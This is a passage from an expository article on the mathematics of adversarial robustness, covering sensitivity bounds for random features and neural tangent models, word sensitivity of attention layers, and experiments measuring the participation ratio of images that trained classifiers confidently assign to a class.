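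Bombari and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing the units. The two units in each pair start with the same weight vector but have opposite output weights, so they cancel and the network outputs zero for every input before training.

### Can enough parameters make a noisy fit robust?

For random features with an activation such as tanh, Bombari and colleagues proved that extra width doesn't remove the steepness caused by fitting noise. In the same paper, they proved a more favourable result for the neural tangent model of a two-layer network with paired units. The theorem makes these assumptions:

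- The inputs satisfy the same conditions as in the random features theorem.
- The activation is nonlinear and even, meaning σ(−t) = σ(t), and its derivative is Lipschitz.
- The number of parameters p = md exceeds the number of samples n by at least a logarithmic factor.
- The number of units m is at most of order d.
- The labels have a typical size of order 1. They may consist entirely of noise.

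If n is at most of order m, the sensitivity at a fresh test input is, with high probability, at most of order

log m · √(nd/p).

Apart from the logarithm, this rate matches the lower bound in Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness. The sensitivity therefore stays bounded once p exceeds nd by a factor of order log²m.

The proof multiplies three bounds. The label vector has length of order √n. The inverse kernel matrix has norm at most of order 1/(md). The third factor is the interaction matrix, as in the random features proof. With an even activation, this matrix grows more slowly with m than the kernel matrix, so wider models have lower sensitivity. In the random features theorem, the two grow at the same rate, so m cancels.

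The two theorems differ in both the activation and the layer that learns, but their different conclusions seem to come mainly from the activation. With an even activation, the tangent model gives the same output for x and −x, so it has no linear part. A linear part lets a correction at one training input add the same slope everywhere. In simulations with d = 1,000, Bombari and colleagues found that the tangent model's sensitivity kept falling with width for the square activation but levelled off for tanh, at a value about ten times as high. Random features models showed the same contrast.

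A direct estimate also suggests that the two models behave alike when they share an activation. Suppose that the inputs are Gaussian, the labels are pure noise with variance 1, and the activation is the square. Let p be the number of fitted parameters, counting each pair of identical starting units once. If p is much larger than n and n is much smaller than d², both models have

sensitivity² ≈ 2nd/p + 4n/d.

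With d = 1,000, n = 400 and p = 400,000, the sensitivity is about 1.9 in both cases. For tanh random features without a ridge penalty, it is about 22 at any large width.

As with random features, the model with the square activation has low sensitivity, but its outputs are close to zero and it learns little of a linear or quadratic target. At a sensitivity of 1.9, its outputs on fresh inputs have a standard deviation of only about 0.04, although the labels it fits have a standard deviation of 1.

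The theorem guarantees bounded sensitivity only when n is well below m and m is at most of order d, so there must be fewer samples than input dimensions. It therefore shows that a network can fit noise smoothly, but not that it can do so while also learning a useful target.

Bombari and colleagues extend the conclusion to some real two-layer networks, because gradient descent on them reaches a similar solution if the starting weights have a suitable scale. This settles a conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj that some two-layer networks attain the rate √(nd/p), but only for the slope at typical inputs, not the steepest slope anywhere. The weights barely move in this regime, so the theorem doesn't cover networks that learn new directions, like the fully trained quadratic network.

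### When a model should be sensitive

Robustness is desirable only against changes that shouldn't affect the answer. In text, changing one word can reverse the meaning. If a user tells a language model to reply "Yes" to positive reviews, replacing "positive" with "negative" in the instruction should change its replies.

*Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2024) compares how strongly two kinds of random features respond to a change in one word of a text. Each word is a vector of s numbers with Euclidean norm √s, so a text of T words has d = Ts coordinates. The paper defines word sensitivity as the largest relative change in the feature vector when one word's vector moves by at most √s.

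For ordinary random features σ(w_j·x), the word sensitivity of a text of T words is provably at most of order 1/√T, provided that m is at least of order d and the activation has bounded slope. The input has length √(Ts), so changing one word moves it by at most a fraction 1/√T of its length, and the features change roughly in proportion. In a text of 100 words, replacing one word changes the features by at most about 10%, ignoring constants. Changing the features by an amount that doesn't shrink as the text gets longer requires replacing a constant fraction of the words.

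Adding more random layers doesn't increase word sensitivity much. The bound for L layers is of order e^(CL)/√T for some constant C, and Bombari and Mondelli expect the true dependence on L to be weaker. In their experiments with film reviews, word sensitivity fell quickly as the text got longer, whether the model had two, four or eight layers.

Attention layers, the main building block of current language models, behave differently. Such a layer replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of all the words' vectors. In the random version, the weight that word i gives to word j is proportional to

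exp(x_i·Wx_j/√s),

where W is a random matrix that stays fixed. Bombari and Mondelli proved that the word sensitivity of this layer doesn't shrink as T grows, as long as s/log⁴s is at least of order T.

Because of the exponential, any word in the text can be replaced by either of two vectors, far apart, that would each receive nearly all the weight from a constant fraction of the words. The outputs at those positions become almost copies of the replacement. Since the two replacements produce very different outputs, at least one of those outputs must be far from the original.

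This difference affects what a model can learn. Bombari and Mondelli trained linear models on ordinary random features and on attention features, and asked whether the models could learn that two texts differing in only one word have different labels. They proved that models with ordinary random features cannot, and they report that models with attention features can.

These results don't imply that ordinary random features make robust predictors. Word sensitivity describes the features before training, and large fitted output weights can turn small changes in the features into large changes in the prediction. Word sensitivity also allows a word's vector to move by up to its full length, much further than in the small attacks that gradient energy describes.

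### Trained image networks

No exact formula for gradient energy covers a deep network trained on natural images. In March 2026, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* studied such networks experimentally. It examines which images a network confidently assigns to a class and how they compare with natural images of that class.

To find such images, the researchers started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to increase the probability of the chosen class. They stopped as soon as it exceeded 90%. They then measured the effective number of directions in which the resulting images vary, using the participation ratio

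(Σ_i v_i)²/Σ_i v_i²,

where the v_i are the variances along the principal directions. If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is k.

In CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 pixel values, natural images of one class have a participation ratio of about 10, while the images a standard network assigned to one class had a ratio of about 3,060. The gap was larger still for CLIP, a model trained to match images with descriptions. With 150,528 pixel values per image, natural images had a ratio of about 20, while the images CLIP matched to "a photo of a bedroom" had a ratio above 135,000. Images it matched to a string of random letters had a similar ratio.

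The researchers call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The gap differs from α, since the image experiments have neither frozen random weights nor a known target function to compare them with. The two also relate differently to robustness, since a low α makes the predictor smoother in absolute terms.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack tended to have lower participation ratios, though the most robust still had a ratio of about 250. For most networks and classes, the generated images looked like noise, but the most robust networks sometimes produced recognisable dogs, horses or deer for classes with unusually low ratios. Robust networks also required larger changes to a noise image before they confidently assigned it to a class. ImageNet networks showed similar trends.

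One proposed explanation for fragility is high dimension. If a class fills almost the whole space of images, every image would have to lie close to it. In a toy calculation, a randomly placed ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions stands in for the class. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rose from low to full.

But the method used to generate the images could produce much of the correlation between fragility and measured dimension by itself. Pure noise has a participation ratio of 3,072, because all pixel values vary equally and independently. Tiny changes to a noise image are enough to make a fragile network assign it to any class, so the resulting images are still almost pure noise. A robust network requires larger changes, which move the images further from noise and can lower the ratio. Fragility could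 therefore cause the high measured dimension.

High-dimensional inputs also don't necessarily make a classifier fragile. If images have 784 pixels but vary in only 32 directions, a linear classifier fitted with the smallest possible coefficients ignores the other 752. An attacker can't change the predicted class by moving an image along those 752 directions, so the image's distance to the other class depends only on the 32 that the classifier uses.
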